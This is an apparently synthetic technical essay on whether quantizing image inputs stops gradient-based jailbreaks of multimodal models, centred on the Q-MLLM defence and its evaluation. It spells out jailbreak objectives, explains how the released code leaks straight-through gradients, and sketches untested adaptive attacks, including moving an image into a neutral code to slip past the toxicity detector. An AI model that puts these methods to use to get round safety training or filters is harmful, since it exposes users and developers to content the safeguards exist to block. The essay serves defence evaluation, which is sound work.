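# Does discretizing model inputs stop optimization-based jailbreaks?

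## How inputs are made discrete and what an optimizing attacker needs

Discretization maps an input to one of a finite set of symbols. Large language models apply it to all the text they read, and some multimodal models (models that accept images or sound as well as text) apply it to images too. It matters for security because of optimization-based jailbreaks, which are inputs found by automatic search that make a model comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. The most efficient searches follow a gradient, a list of derivatives that shows which way to change each number in the input. Rounding to the nearest symbol has no useful gradient, so Q-MLLM, a proposed defence, places such a step between the image and the language model.

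### From text and pixels to symbols

A language model computes with vectors, so text has to be converted to vectors first. A tokenizer cuts the string into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, mostly words and parts of words, and replaces each piece with its number in that vocabulary. The string "unhappy cat" might become the pieces "un", "happy" and "cat", with the numbers 17, 902 and 45. The model then fetches rows 17, 902 and 45 of a large table, the embedding matrix, and passes them to its first layer. Vocabularies are large (Google's Gemma 4 has about 262,000 entries), but no entry lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so anyone who wants to change the text has to swap whole pieces.

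Pixels are whole numbers too, usually from 0 to 255 per colour channel, but the steps are so fine that attackers treat them as continuous. A neural network called the encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$, often one per small patch. A model can pass these vectors on as they are, after a learned resizing. Or it can quantize them. In vector quantization the model holds a codebook, a fixed list of vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$ called codes, and replaces each $h$ by the nearest one:

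$$h \;\mapsto\; e_k, \qquad k = \arg\min_{j} \lVert h - e_j \rVert .$$

The encoder and the quantizer together make up the image tokenizer. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* that the formula divides the space of encoder outputs into cells, one per code, and every output in a cell becomes that cell's code. In a one-dimensional codebook with codes at 0 and 1, for example, encoder outputs of 0.3 and 0.49 both become 0, while 0.51 becomes 1.

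The distance from $h$, in the cell of code $e_a$, to its border with a neighbouring code $e_b$ follows from elementary geometry:

$$d = \frac{\lVert h - e_b\rVert^2 - \lVert h - e_a\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert e_a - e_b\rVert}.$$

For $h = 0.3$ this gives $(0.49 - 0.09)/2 = 0.2$, as expected. The closer a vector is to a cell's border, the smaller the disturbance needed to change the output. Inside a cell, the derivative of the output with respect to $h$ is zero. On the border, the output jumps and has no derivative, but borders have zero volume, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

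This is a problem for developers as well as attackers, because developers also need gradients to train the encoder. They usually use the straight-through estimator, which treats the rounding step as the identity function when computing gradients.

### Which models quantize images

*UniCode* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways of joining images to a language model: projecting continuous features into the model's embedding space, adding image codes to the text vocabulary, or using a single codebook for both images and text. The first is still the most common. *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026), which compares methods of coding images, found that continuous inputs were dominant in January 2026, and most of the open models that developers have described since then also use them.

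The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a vision encoder, a small projector network and a language model, with no codebook between them. Kimi K3 appears to keep that layout. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists a vision encoder with 401 million parameters, and AI4Industry's *MoonViT-V2*, a repackaging of that encoder, mentions a projector into the shared embedding space. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a vision encoder in most model sizes, but the 12-billion-parameter version has no encoder and instead multiplies raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels by a single matrix. Both designs are continuous. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 are also continuous, as is Qwen3.5-4B, which *MoETok* (2026) lists under continuous representations.

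Fewer models take images as discrete codes, but work on them is active. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model from Swiss public institutions that adds 131,072 image codes and 4,096 audio codes to a text vocabulary of 131,072 entries. Image codes and words go through the same embedding lookup. Meituan's *LongCat-Next* (2026) also feeds its language model discrete image codes, and *Emu3.5* (2025) uses 1,024 of them for a 512-by-512-pixel image. Emu3-Chat, Tar, UniAR and Liquid also take images as codes.

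Some models use both continuous and discrete image representations. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a continuous encoder for reading images and discrete codes for generating them, so an attacker's image passes through the continuous encoder and is not quantized.

Inconsistent terminology makes it hard to tell which models discretize their inputs. Engineers use "visual token" for any vector that occupies a place in the sequence, so Gemma 4 has up to 1,120 visual tokens per image, though none of them is a discrete code. "Early fusion" sometimes means that all inputs become discrete tokens, and sometimes only that training mixed images and text from the start, as it did for Kimi K2.5. A "quantized model" is usually one whose weights, rather than inputs, are stored in fewer bits. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) counted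 closed systems from Google and OpenAI among those that tokenize every modality, but the only open family of that kind they could attack was Meta's Chameleon.

Developers long avoided discrete codes for image understanding because rounding discards detail, but the resulting loss in performance has shrunk. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of bits each image patch can carry, which is at most $L \log_2 C$ for $L$ codebooks of $C$ codes each. With one codebook of 16,384 codes (14 bits), a small test model averaged 51.2 on eight image-understanding benchmarks. With sixteen such codebooks (224 bits) and the paper's own method of combining them, the average rose to 65.3, against 64.6 for unquantized features. The full-size model came within a point of Qwen3-VL on questions about scanned documents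 (95.4 against 96.1) but stayed far behind on MMMU-Pro, a harder test of reasoning about images (40.8 against 55.9).

So the defence is no longer confined to weak models. But a quantizer can filter an attack only if it acts as an input bottleneck, a step near the input that every signal must pass and that limits what gets through. Zou and colleagues improved accuracy by letting more through. It is a natural guess that 224 bits per patch also carry more of an attacker's pattern than 14 do, but they ran no attacks to test this.

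### What the attacker optimizes

Write $x$ for the text of the forbidden request, $v$ for the image the attacker controls, and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ for the opening words of a compliant answer, something like "Sure, here are the steps for" followed by the subject of the request. The attacker looks for the image that makes this opening most probable:

$$\max_{v}\; J(v) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p\,(y_j \mid v,\, x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

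The opening serves as a proxy for the whole answer. A model writes one token at a time, conditioning each on what it has already written, so an answer that begins by complying tends to keep complying. To make one image work with many requests, the attacker sums $J$ over a training set of requests. A text attack uses a string of extra tokens in place of $v$.

The choice of opening matters a good deal. When Rando and colleagues optimized images against Chameleon with "Sure" alone as the target, they obtained forbidden answers for 13.8% or 18.8% of requests, depending on the variant of their attack. With a longer opening that named the subject, the figures were 71.3% and 70.0%. An extra term that pushed down the probability of a refusal made things worse. (They measured all this with a differentiable substitute in the quantizer's place, so these figures show what a good objective is worth rather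 than how the unmodified model holds up.)

Against a model with continuous image features the rest is routine. The attacker computes the derivative of $J$ with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel a small step in the direction of its sign, and repeats this a few hundred times. With a quantizer in the way, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial e_k}\cdot\frac{\partial e_k}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial v},$$

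and the middle factor is zero. So is the product, its sign is zero as well, and the image never moves. The outer factors are intact, though. The language model is differentiable in the vectors it receives, and the encoder is differentiable in the pixels. One link in the chain is missing, and everything on either side of it still works.

How much this hurts depends on what the attacker can get at:

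- With the weights of the whole system (white-box access), the attacker can compute every derivative that exists and can replace any part of the model while searching. Rando and colleagues assume this.
- With the weights of the image tokenizer alone, the attacker can steer the encoder's output but cannot see what the language model makes of it. This is realistic wherever a developer builds on a published tokenizer. It is also cheap, since the language model, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues note, has ten to a hundred times as many parameters.
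- With output probabilities, the attacker can compute the value of $J$ for any image but not its slope, and has to search by trial and comparison.
- With the text of the answers alone, the attacker learns only whether the model refused and what it wrote instead.

In the last two cases, both forms of black-box access, the attacker never had gradients from the target, so a zero derivative removes nothing they were using. If quantization helps there, it must be because rounding erases the small changes that guide the search.

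How far the attacker may alter the image also matters. Research on image classifiers usually sets a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel, such as 4/255, so that the altered image still looks innocent. Someone jailbreaking a chatbot they are using themselves has no one to deceive and can upload coloured static, so Rando and colleagues set no limit. A budget makes more sense when the attacker plants the image where somebody else's assistant will read it. A defence that holds at 4/255 may therefore help against planted images but be useless against users who upload their own.

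### Two meanings of "stops"

The claim that discretization stops these attacks can mean that it blocks the attacker's gradient, which is true for an exact nearest-code quantizer by the argument above. It can also mean that no harmful input exists, or that nobody can find one with a reasonable amount of effort. Users of the defence care about this second meaning, which does not follow from the first.

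Discretizing an input can block gradient ascent without blocking a simple search. Suppose a device rounds any number between 0 and 1 to the nearest tenth and malfunctions when the result is 0.7. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient ascent starting at 0.2 never moves. Trying 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on finds the fault on the eighth attempt.

Researchers call this gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the harmful inputs. Ordinary gradient attacks then fail, and the model looks safer than it is. To test such a defence, evaluators need an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. Against a quantizer, the attacker might supply an artificial derivative for the quantization step, target the encoder to push $h$ across a border, or search without gradients. Only results from adaptive attacks can test the second claim.

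Real codebooks allow too many code sequences to test one by one. An image with 1,024 positions and 16,384 possible codes at each has $2^{14{,}336}$ possible sequences. Safety training can cover only a tiny fraction of them, so having a finite number of inputs does not by itself make a model safe. But the large number of sequences does not prove that a harmful one exists, or that any image produces it. A defence can also be useful without being perfect. If it increased the computation needed for an attack from an hour to a century, most people would say that it stops the attack.

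Text inputs have always been discrete, and this has not kept text models safe. A text attacker must swap whole tokens instead of making small changes to pixels, which is the same constraint that a quantizer is supposed to impose on an image attacker. Rando and colleagues attacked the smaller Chameleon model with greedy coordinate gradient, a method that uses derivatives at the embedding table to shortlist token swaps and then tests the candidates on the model. With 20 tokens and 200 steps, the attack obtained forbidden answers for 63.8% of requests, compared with 2.5% for the bare requests. The team estimated that a successful text attack took roughly three times the computation of a successful image attack through their differentiable substitute, which is enough to slow an attacker but not to stop one.

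Images differ from text in one way that could make a codebook more protective than a vocabulary. A text attacker can write almost any token sequence directly, but an image attacker submits pixels and gets whatever codes the encoder assigns, so some harmful sequences may be out of reach. Two other differences favour the attacker. A Chameleon image has 1,024 positions to fill instead of 20, and the encoder's output changes smoothly with every pixel until it is rounded.

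## A quantized image input proposed as a jailbreak defence

*Q-MLLM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest attempt to use a codebook to prevent an image attacker from producing harmful inputs. It builds on the design of LLaVA-1.5, an open model with continuous image features, and adds vector quantization between the image encoder and the language model. The paper assumes a white-box attacker. NDSS, a computer security conference, published it in February 2026.

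### Two codebooks

Q-MLLM passes each image through CLIP, a vision encoder trained to match images with captions. CLIP splits a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 patches and produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each. It also produces a CLS vector that summarizes the whole image. Models like LLaVA-1.5 normally discard the CLS vector, but Q-MLLM keeps it. A small projector network then maps all 577 vectors into the language model's embedding space.

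The defence replaces each patch vector with the nearest of 16,000 codes in the patch codebook, and the language model receives the 576 resulting codes together with the text. Each code carries about 14 bits, so the input bottleneck is as narrow as the 14-bit setting that Zou and colleagues tried.

The semantic codebook has only 128 codes and is used to detect toxic images. The language model never receives its output. To calibrate the detector, Zhao and colleagues ran 50 images for each of seven toxic categories (pornography, blood, insulting gestures, alcohol, cigarettes, guns and knives) and 500 neutral images through the trained model, and recorded the code nearest to each image's CLS vector. If more than 60% of the images at a code belong to one toxic category, the code gets that label. For example, if ten calibration images are assigned to code 12 and eight of them show knives, the model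 will reject any later image whose CLS vector is nearest to code 12, before the language model receives any input.

Training has two stages. In the first, Zhao and colleagues freeze the encoder and the language model and train the projector and both codebooks on about 558,000 captioned images. Each codebook has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{vq} = \lVert e_k - \mathrm{sg}[h]\rVert^2 + 0.25\,\lVert h - \mathrm{sg}[e_k]\rVert^2 ,$$

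where sg (stop-gradient) marks a value that counts as a constant when computing derivatives. The term on the left pulls the code toward the vector it replaces. The term on the right, called the commitment loss, pulls the vector toward its code. The training objective also rewards correct captions and pulls the semantic code toward the language model's own representation of the caption, which makes the CLS vector more useful for detection. In the second stage they freeze the projector and codebooks and train the language model on 665,000 conversations about images.

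Neither stage needs examples of attacks, and the method adds little computing time. One pass through both stages took about 30 hours on a single GPU, compared with 29 for LLaVA-1.5, and an average answer took 1.18 seconds instead of 1.13.

### Why rounding should defeat an optimizer

Zhao and colleagues give four reasons why the patch codebook should stop optimized images:

- Rounding to the nearest code blocks the attacker's gradient.
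- Attacks usually change each pixel by about 1/255 at a time, and a step that leaves every patch vector in its cell achieves nothing.
- The attacker has to build the input from 16,000 fixed vectors. A continuous model accepts any vector at all, including ones unlike anything it met in training.
- Rounding introduces an error of its own, which acts as noise and drowns a carefully tuned perturbation.

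The defence doesn't depend on recognizing a particular attack, which is an advantage because a filter trained on known attacks may miss new ones.

### Results against four attacks

Two of the attacks in the evaluation optimize pixels. ImgJP searches for an image that makes the model begin an affirmative answer, and Zhao and colleagues ran it on the 520 forbidden requests in AdvBench, a public test set. VAA (visual adversarial attack) searches for image noise that makes toxic text more likely, and they ran it on 40 requests.

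The other two, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, need no pixel optimization. FigStep writes the forbidden content into the picture as text, and MM-SafetyBench uses an image generator to depict it. Neither requires access to the model's weights, and an attacker can send the same pictures to any model.

The table gives defence success rates. The last column gives Q-MLLM's rate on text-only harmful requests, a control that Zhao and colleagues report in an appendix.

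| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | Q-MLLM-7B | Q-MLLM-7B, no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP, budget 8/255 | 58.5% | 100% | not reported |
| ImgJP, budget 16/255 | 54.4% | 100% | not reported |
| ImgJP, no budget | 26.2% | 100% | not reported |
| VAA, no budget | 50.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| FigStep | 43.0% | 96.6% | 100% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 64.8% | 96.5% | 100% |

ImgJP succeeds more often against LLaVA-1.5 as the budget rises, but it never succeeds against Q-MLLM. VAA succeeds against Q-MLLM on one request out of 40. Q-MLLM stops an average of 98.4% of attacks across the six rows. The next best defence, ETA, checks both the image and the finished answer and averages 92.1%. CAT, which trains the language model to resist attacks, stopped 95.0% of VAA attacks but only 58.2% of those in MM-SafetyBench.

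Part of the gap to LLaVA-1.5 could come from the language models, which differ in how readily they refuse. Zhao and colleagues list Vicuna-7B for LLaVA-1.5 and Llama2-7B for Q-MLLM-7B, although they cite the Vicuna reference for the latter. But this probably does not explain the whole gap, because the pattern recurs in other pairs. LLaVA-Next-8B and Q-MLLM-8B both build on Llama 3 8B, yet against ImgJP with no budget the first scored 53.8% and the second 100%. InstructBLIP, an older model that connects images to text differently, went from 33.2% to 100% when the team added the codebooks.

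GPT-4o judged whether each answer was toxic, so a garbled or off-topic answer counts as a successful defence, just as a refusal does. This matters especially for FigStep, where Zhao and colleagues attribute the high defence rate to rounding, which they say degrades the harmful content in the picture. If so, some of the protection may come from the model being unable to read what the attacker wrote.

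Zhao and colleagues tested the semantic detector separately on ordinary toxic photographs, asking the model to describe them. The detector raised the defence success rate from 1.0% for LLaVA-1.5 to 75.9%, and the model wrongly rejected 3.6% of neutral images. The success rate ranged from 62.9% on insulting gestures to 92.3% on pornography. These photographs were not optimized to jailbreak the model, so the result is little evidence of resistance to attack. The detector may also have contributed to the jailbreak results, for example by rejecting a generated picture of a gun. How much it contributed is unknown, because the paper reports no jailbreak test with the detector switched off.

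### What the rounding costs

On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with pictures, Q-MLLM-7B scored 66.2% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 61.2%. Q-MLLM-7B did worse on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, with an average F1 score of 78.9 compared with 83.3 for LLaVA-1.5. On MM-Vet, a broader test of visual conversation, its overall score was only slightly lower (27.9 compared with 29.2), but the gap was larger for recognizing what a picture shows (27.2 compared with 33.1).

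Further training on a better dataset recovered most of the loss. The improved Q-MLLM-7B reached 29.8 on MM-Vet and slightly passed LLaVA-1.5 on POPE. Its score for reading text in images rose from 19.4 to 21.9, just above LLaVA-1.5's 21.2. Zhao and colleagues report no attack results for this improved model. Testing it with FigStep would have shown whether a model that reads text in images better is also easier to jailbreak with images.

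### How gradients got through the quantizer

To show the mechanism at work, Zhao and colleagues plot the attacker's loss while ImgJP, with no budget, works on a single forbidden request for 2,000 iterations. A lower loss means that the affirmative answer has become more probable. Against LLaVA-1.5 the loss drops below 50 within about 500 iterations. Against Q-MLLM the outcome depends on the step size:

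- At the standard step of 1/255, the loss falls for about 250 iterations and then stays flat.
- At 4/255 it makes larger jumps and takes about 500 iterations to settle. Zhao and colleagues attribute the jumps to patch vectors crossing into new cells.
- At the smallest step it barely changes and settles at a much higher value. The text gives this step as 0.5/255, while the label on the plot in the conference version by Zhao and colleagues gives 0.25/255.

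The comparison fits the argument about small steps but not the claim that quantization blocks the gradient. If the gradient were exactly zero, the loss would be flat from the first iteration, but it falls for 250 iterations. Zhao and colleagues describe no random changes to the image that could have lowered it, which implies that some gradient was reaching the pixels.

The released model code suggests how. Hugging Face's *qllava-1.5 / qllava_final.py*, a file from the account that hosts the model, computes the quantizer's output as

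$$\tilde h = h + \mathrm{sg}[\,e_k - h\,].$$

The value of this expression is $e_k$, so the language model receives the code. The expression's derivative with respect to $h$ is 1 because the bracket is treated as a constant. This is the straight-through estimator, and a comment in Hugging Face's *qllava-next / qllava3_test.py*, a version of the implementation for LLaVA-NeXT, labels it as such. Anyone who loads either file and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels gets a substitute gradient by default. The implementation does contain a stop-gradient, as Zhao and colleagues say, but it covers only the difference between the code and the vector $h$, so gradients still pass through $h$ itself.

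These files are undated model code, and the script that ran the attacks may have worked differently. The code also differs from the paper in places (for example, it weights the patch codebook's commitment loss by 0.5 instead of the paper's 0.25). So it is an inference that the reported attacks used straight-through gradients, though that would explain why the loss changed at all.

The LLaVA-1.5 file contains another possible explanation for the early drop. It returns the sum of the language model's loss and the patch codebook's loss, which includes the commitment term. An attack that minimized this sum would partly be reducing the rounding error. The derivative of $\lVert h - e_k\rVert^2$ with respect to $h$ is $2(h - e_k)$, so gradient descent on this term moves $h$ toward its current code. With codes at 0 and 1, a vector at 0.3 would move toward 0 and away from the border at 0.5. This would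 make it harder for the attack to change the vector's code, but the attacker could fix the problem by removing the codebook loss from the sum.

Small steps alone should not trap an attack, because they add up. A vector at 0.3 that moves 0.01 toward the border each time crosses it on the 21st step. As long as no code changes, the language model receives the same input and the derivative stays the same, which gives some reason to expect successive steps to point the same way under a straight-through gradient. And 2,000 steps of 0.25/255 could carry a pixel across its full range almost twice. If the attack stalled anyway, its steps must have stopped moving in a useful direction. The substitute gradient may have been too inaccurate, or the extra loss term may have held the vectors back. Both are problems with the particular search, and a better one might not have them.

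The code also swaps the patch and feature axes before cutting the array into vectors of 4,096 numbers, so each vector it rounds contains about seven features from all 576 patches ($4096/576 \approx 7.1$), instead of all the features of one patch. If the models in the evaluation had this layout, the experiment tested an unusual kind of rounding across the whole image, and its results may not carry over to image tokenizers that quantize each patch separately.

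### What the model refuses without a picture

The text-only control affects how much the headline results can prove. On the VAA requests, Q-MLLM-7B scored 97.5% both with the optimized image and with no image. The single failure was a request for a tweet defending a racist claim, which the model also answers without an image. Zhao and colleagues attribute this failure to the language model's safety training, not the quantizer. They then edited the language model's weights to make it refuse this request, and the score rose to 100%.

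That seems right about the failure. But by the same reasoning, the 39 successes show only that the optimized images made no difference, which would happen whether the quantizer neutralized every harmful image or the search never found one. There was no control for ImgJP, so it is unclear how many of the 520 requests the model would have refused anyway.

FigStep and MM-SafetyBench are more informative, because there the picture does make a difference. Without an image the model scored 100% on both sets of requests. With the images, 3.4% of the FigStep attacks and 3.5% of the MM-SafetyBench attacks succeeded. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that quantization does not completely neutralize adversarial visual features. (Their abstract describes a perfect record against jailbreaks "except in one arguable case", which is true only of the two gradient attacks.)

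So people have made images that jailbreak Q-MLLM without any optimization, yet ImgJP, which could change every pixel by any amount, found none for 520 requests. The comparison is loose because the attacks use different requests and present them differently. Still, it suggests that ImgJP more likely failed because its search was poor than because no such images existed, which is the pattern that gradient masking produces.

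### No attack designed for this defence

Zhao and colleagues ran ImgJP and VAA in their original setups, and the only adjustment they describe is changing the step size for the loss curves. They report no adaptive attack. They didn't test a better substitute gradient or target the encoder, which is still an ordinary CLIP network. They also didn't try to disguise a toxic photograph from the semantic detector, though an attacker would only have to move one vector into a neutral cell.

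This weakens the noise argument in particular. Random noise hampers an attacker who cannot predict it, but a quantizer always produces the same codes for the same picture. An attacker with the weights can therefore compute those codes at every step and include the rounding error in the optimization. The noise argument is more convincing for an image optimized on another model without accounting for Q-MLLM's rounding.

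A finite codebook does not guarantee protection against optimization-based jailbreaks, just as a finite vocabulary does not guarantee it for text models. Zhao and colleagues say they cannot guarantee robustness against random-search methods such as Square Attack, which need no gradients. They expect such attacks to be difficult because a jailbreak has a more complex objective than fooling an image classifier, the models are large, and the attacker has only 16,000 codes to work with. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

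A copy of the model card for *Q-MLLM* lists a second version that uses the image tokenizer UniTok. The card gives the same 98.4% average against jailbreaks for this version, with no breakdown by attack. Searches for the defence's name and code found no later attack aimed at it. This is weak evidence that the defence is strong, because the card shows only 26 downloads in a month and few people may have tried to break it.

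## When rounding removes a perturbation

A quantizer could make a model safer even if the attacker had perfect gradients, because it erases some changes to the image. If a change leaves every encoder output in its original cell, the language model receives the same input. The amount of protection depends on how far the outputs lie from their cell borders and how strongly the encoder amplifies pixel changes.

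### The distance to the next code

Take a vector $h$ whose nearest code is $e_a$, and let $e_b$ be any other code. The border between the two consists of all points equally far from both. Define

$$f(h) = \lVert h - e_b\rVert^2 - \lVert h - e_a\rVert^2 ,$$

which is positive on the $e_a$ side and zero on the border. Multiplying out the squares cancels the $\lVert h\rVert^2$ terms and leaves

$$f(h) = 2\,h\cdot(e_a - e_b) + \lVert e_b\rVert^2 - \lVert e_a\rVert^2 .$$

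This expression is linear in $h$, so the border is flat. $f(h)$ falls fastest when $h$ moves in the direction from $e_a$ to $e_b$, at a rate of $2\lVert e_a - e_b\rVert$ per unit of distance. Dividing $f(h)$ by that rate gives the formula stated earlier for the distance to the border, $f(h)/(2\lVert e_a - e_b\rVert)$. The margin of $h$ is the smallest of these distances over all other codes $e_b$, which is the least $h$ must move to get a different code.

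Now suppose that the encoder stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, so that a change $\delta$ to the image moves each encoder output by at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert$. Let $d_{\min}$ be the smallest margin among all the vectors of the image. Then no code changes as long as

$$\lVert\delta\rVert < \frac{d_{\min}}{L}.$$

This guarantee holds against every attack, whether or not it uses gradients. But the length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ grows with the number of pixel values changed. A 336-by-336-pixel colour image has 338,688 pixel values, so changing each by 4/255 gives a length of $\tfrac{4}{255}\sqrt{338{,}688} \approx 9.1$.

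In the earlier example with codes at 0 and 1, the margin of $h = 0.3$ was 0.2. Suppose the encoder has a slope of 10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Then a pixel change of 0.02, or about 5/255, brings $h$ to the border, and any larger change flips the code. A budget of 4/255 is too small to flip the code, but 8/255 is enough. If $h$ had started at 0.49, a change of 1/255 would have flipped it.

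In that last case, the encoder output moves only from 0.49 to about 0.53, but the language model's input jumps from 0 to 1. Rounding therefore magnifies changes that cross a cell border, even though it erases those that stay inside a cell.

The guarantee holds only if all of an image's hundreds of codes stay the same. Suppose each vector has a 1% chance of lying within the attacker's reach of a border, independently of the others. The chance that none of 576 vectors does is $0.99^{576}$, or about 0.3%. (The vectors aren't really independent, since the encoder mixes information between patches, but the calculation shows how quickly the chance falls as the number of vectors grows.) The smallest margin in the image limits the guarantee, and with so many vectors that margin is nearly always tiny.

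Measurements on a real image tokenizer fit this. In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) added random noise to medical images and counted how many codes changed in MedITok, a tokenizer trained on such images. Noise of up to 2/255 changed 28% of the codes, and noise of up to 8/255 changed 75%. (They scaled pixels from −1 to 1, so these amounts are half as large on the usual 0-to-1 scale.) Rounding did not erase the noise, yet a multimodal model that reads MedITok's codes still answered 98% or 99% of simple questions about the images correctly. An attack on such a model has to change at least one code, but changing codes is far from enough for it to succeed.

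### Rounding the pixels themselves

The simplest quantizer rounds each pixel value without using an encoder. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) reduced images to $i$ bits per colour channel by multiplying each value by $2^i - 1$, rounding to a whole number and dividing by $2^i - 1$. With one bit, every pixel of a greyscale image becomes black or white.

MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, needs only one bit per pixel. A pixel that starts below 0.20 or above 0.80 keeps its rounded value even if an attacker moves it by 0.30. Rounding raised the classifier's accuracy from 0% to 100% on images altered by one of the strongest attacks of the time, and lowered it by 0.1 percentage points on unaltered images. Accuracy stayed at 0% under a related attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount.

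On ImageNet photographs, rounding to four bits raised average accuracy over nine attacks from 2.8% to 52.1%. But accuracy was only 4% against the basic iterative method, which takes repeated small steps along the sign of the gradient. That attack had changed nearly every pixel value by about 1/255, far less than the 17/255 step of four-bit rounding.

A short calculation suggests how such a small pattern got through. If pixel values are spread evenly, raising them all by one level pushes one value in 17 across a rounding border, and each of those jumps by 17 levels, so the average shift is still one level. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, about 8,900 of the 150,528 values would jump, which leaves plenty of the attacker's pattern in a coarser form. Xu and colleagues' own measurements show that the attack's largest change to any pixel was the smallest of all the attacks they ran on ImageNet.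 Yet they suspected that their method did badly here because the attack makes larger changes than others.

None of these attackers knew about the rounding. Xu and colleagues advised against using it alone because an image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51 looks uniformly grey, but one-bit rounding can turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker wants. They proposed comparing the model's predictions before and after rounding (and smoothing) and rejecting the image if the predictions differ. An adaptive attack on this detector succeeded on 68% of MNIST images when it could change pixels freely, and on 1% when no pixel could change by more than 0.3.

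Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) then tested rounding against attackers who knew about it and used a smooth stand-in for the rounding step to get gradients. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* gives these results for ordinarily trained classifiers, where each arrow runs from no rounding to rounding:

| Images | Budget | Levels per channel | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
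|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 2 | 99.2% → 98.8% | 0.0% → 75.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | 2 | 91.2% → 77.2% | 0.0% → 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 2/255 | 8 | 95.0% → 83.7% | 4.2% → 9.1% |
| ImageNet | 1/255 | 8 | 94.5% → 88.1% | 27.5% → 30.8% |

The ImageNet attack took a single step, so an attack with more steps would probably lower both figures. Among the tests on colour photographs, rounding helped most when Chen and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 images to two levels per channel and retrained the classifier on them. Accuracy under attack rose to 46.4%, but accuracy without an attack fell to 80.4%. For a classifier already trained on attacked images, rounding added less than two points.

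They also built codebooks of whole colours from the training data, which is vector quantization applied to single pixels. With 300 colours, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was 91.3% accurate without an attack and 7.6% accurate under attack, so fitting the codes to the data hardly helped.

They attribute this to a trade-off between margins and detail. A few widely spaced codes leave wide margins but discard information the classifier needs, and adding codes to restore it narrows the margins. The trade-off doesn't arise for MNIST because nearly all its pixels are already close to black or white, whereas pixel values in colour photographs have no such gap.

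Chen and colleagues also derived a test for which codes an attacker can reach. If a pixel $x$ has nearest code $c^*$, a change of at most $\varepsilon$ can only take it to codes $c$ that satisfy

$$\lVert x - c\rVert < \lVert x - c^*\rVert + 2\varepsilon .$$

This follows from the triangle inequality, since the change can bring $x$ at most $\varepsilon$ closer to $c$ and at most $\varepsilon$ further from $c^*$. For $x = 0.3$ and codes at 0 and 1, code 1 becomes reachable once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.2, which matches the margin computed above. If the classifier gives the right answer for every combination of reachable codes, no attack within the budget can succeed.

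At a budget of 0.1, this test certified 96.4% of MNIST images. At 0.3 it certified only 4.3%, mostly because there were too many combinations to check. In the median MNIST image, about 47 of the 784 pixels could change code. For CIFAR-10 with 300 colours, the median image had about $300^{276}$ reachable versions. That gives an attacker many versions to search, but it doesn't prove that any of them fools the classifier.

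Chen and colleagues expect the same argument to apply to patches as well as pixels. Image tokenizers have one advantage, because training shapes the vectors they round. The commitment loss that Zhao and colleagues used for Q-MLLM pulls encoder outputs toward their codes, which could in principle create the gaps that MNIST has naturally. But the codes that changed under random noise suggest that MedITok's training left many vectors close to a border between codes.

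The other way to strengthen the guarantee is to lower $L$, and this has worked better. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that classification accuracy with the UniTok tokenizer fell to 0% under attack at 2/255. Retraining only the encoder on attacked images raised the average to as much as 65.1%. The codebook did not change, so it cannot explain the improvement.

### Natural corruption is an easier test

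Some evidence for discrete codes comes from images that nobody designed to fool a model. Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, added a codebook of 1,024 codes to vision transformers, which read an image as a sequence of patches. They trained one version on the codes alone and another on codes together with ordinary pixel features. For their largest model, trained on ImageNet, the results were as follows (the last column is an error score, so lower is better):

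| Input | ImageNet accuracy | Sketches | Photographs repainted in the style of artworks | Fog, blur, noise and similar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 78.7% | 28.6% | 10.4% | 53.5 |
| Codes only | 78.7% | 39.1% | 22.2% | 55.2 |
| Both | 79.5% | 34.6% | 19.4% | 46.2 |

The codes clearly helped with sketches and repainted photographs. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the model learning shape, because a single code carries too little local texture to identify an object and the model has to learn how the patches fit together. Unrounded features from a network with the same design as the tokenizer's encoder brought no improvement, so at least part of the gain came from the discrete codes.

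But the version that takes only codes as input did slightly worse on corrupted images than the version with no codes, when it should have done best if the codes worked mainly by rounding noise away. With a larger training set, codes alone beat pixels on corruptions (45.9 against 49.6, where lower is better), though using both was again much better, at 38.7. Increasing the codebook from 1,024 codes to 8,192 changed the corruption score by less than a point.

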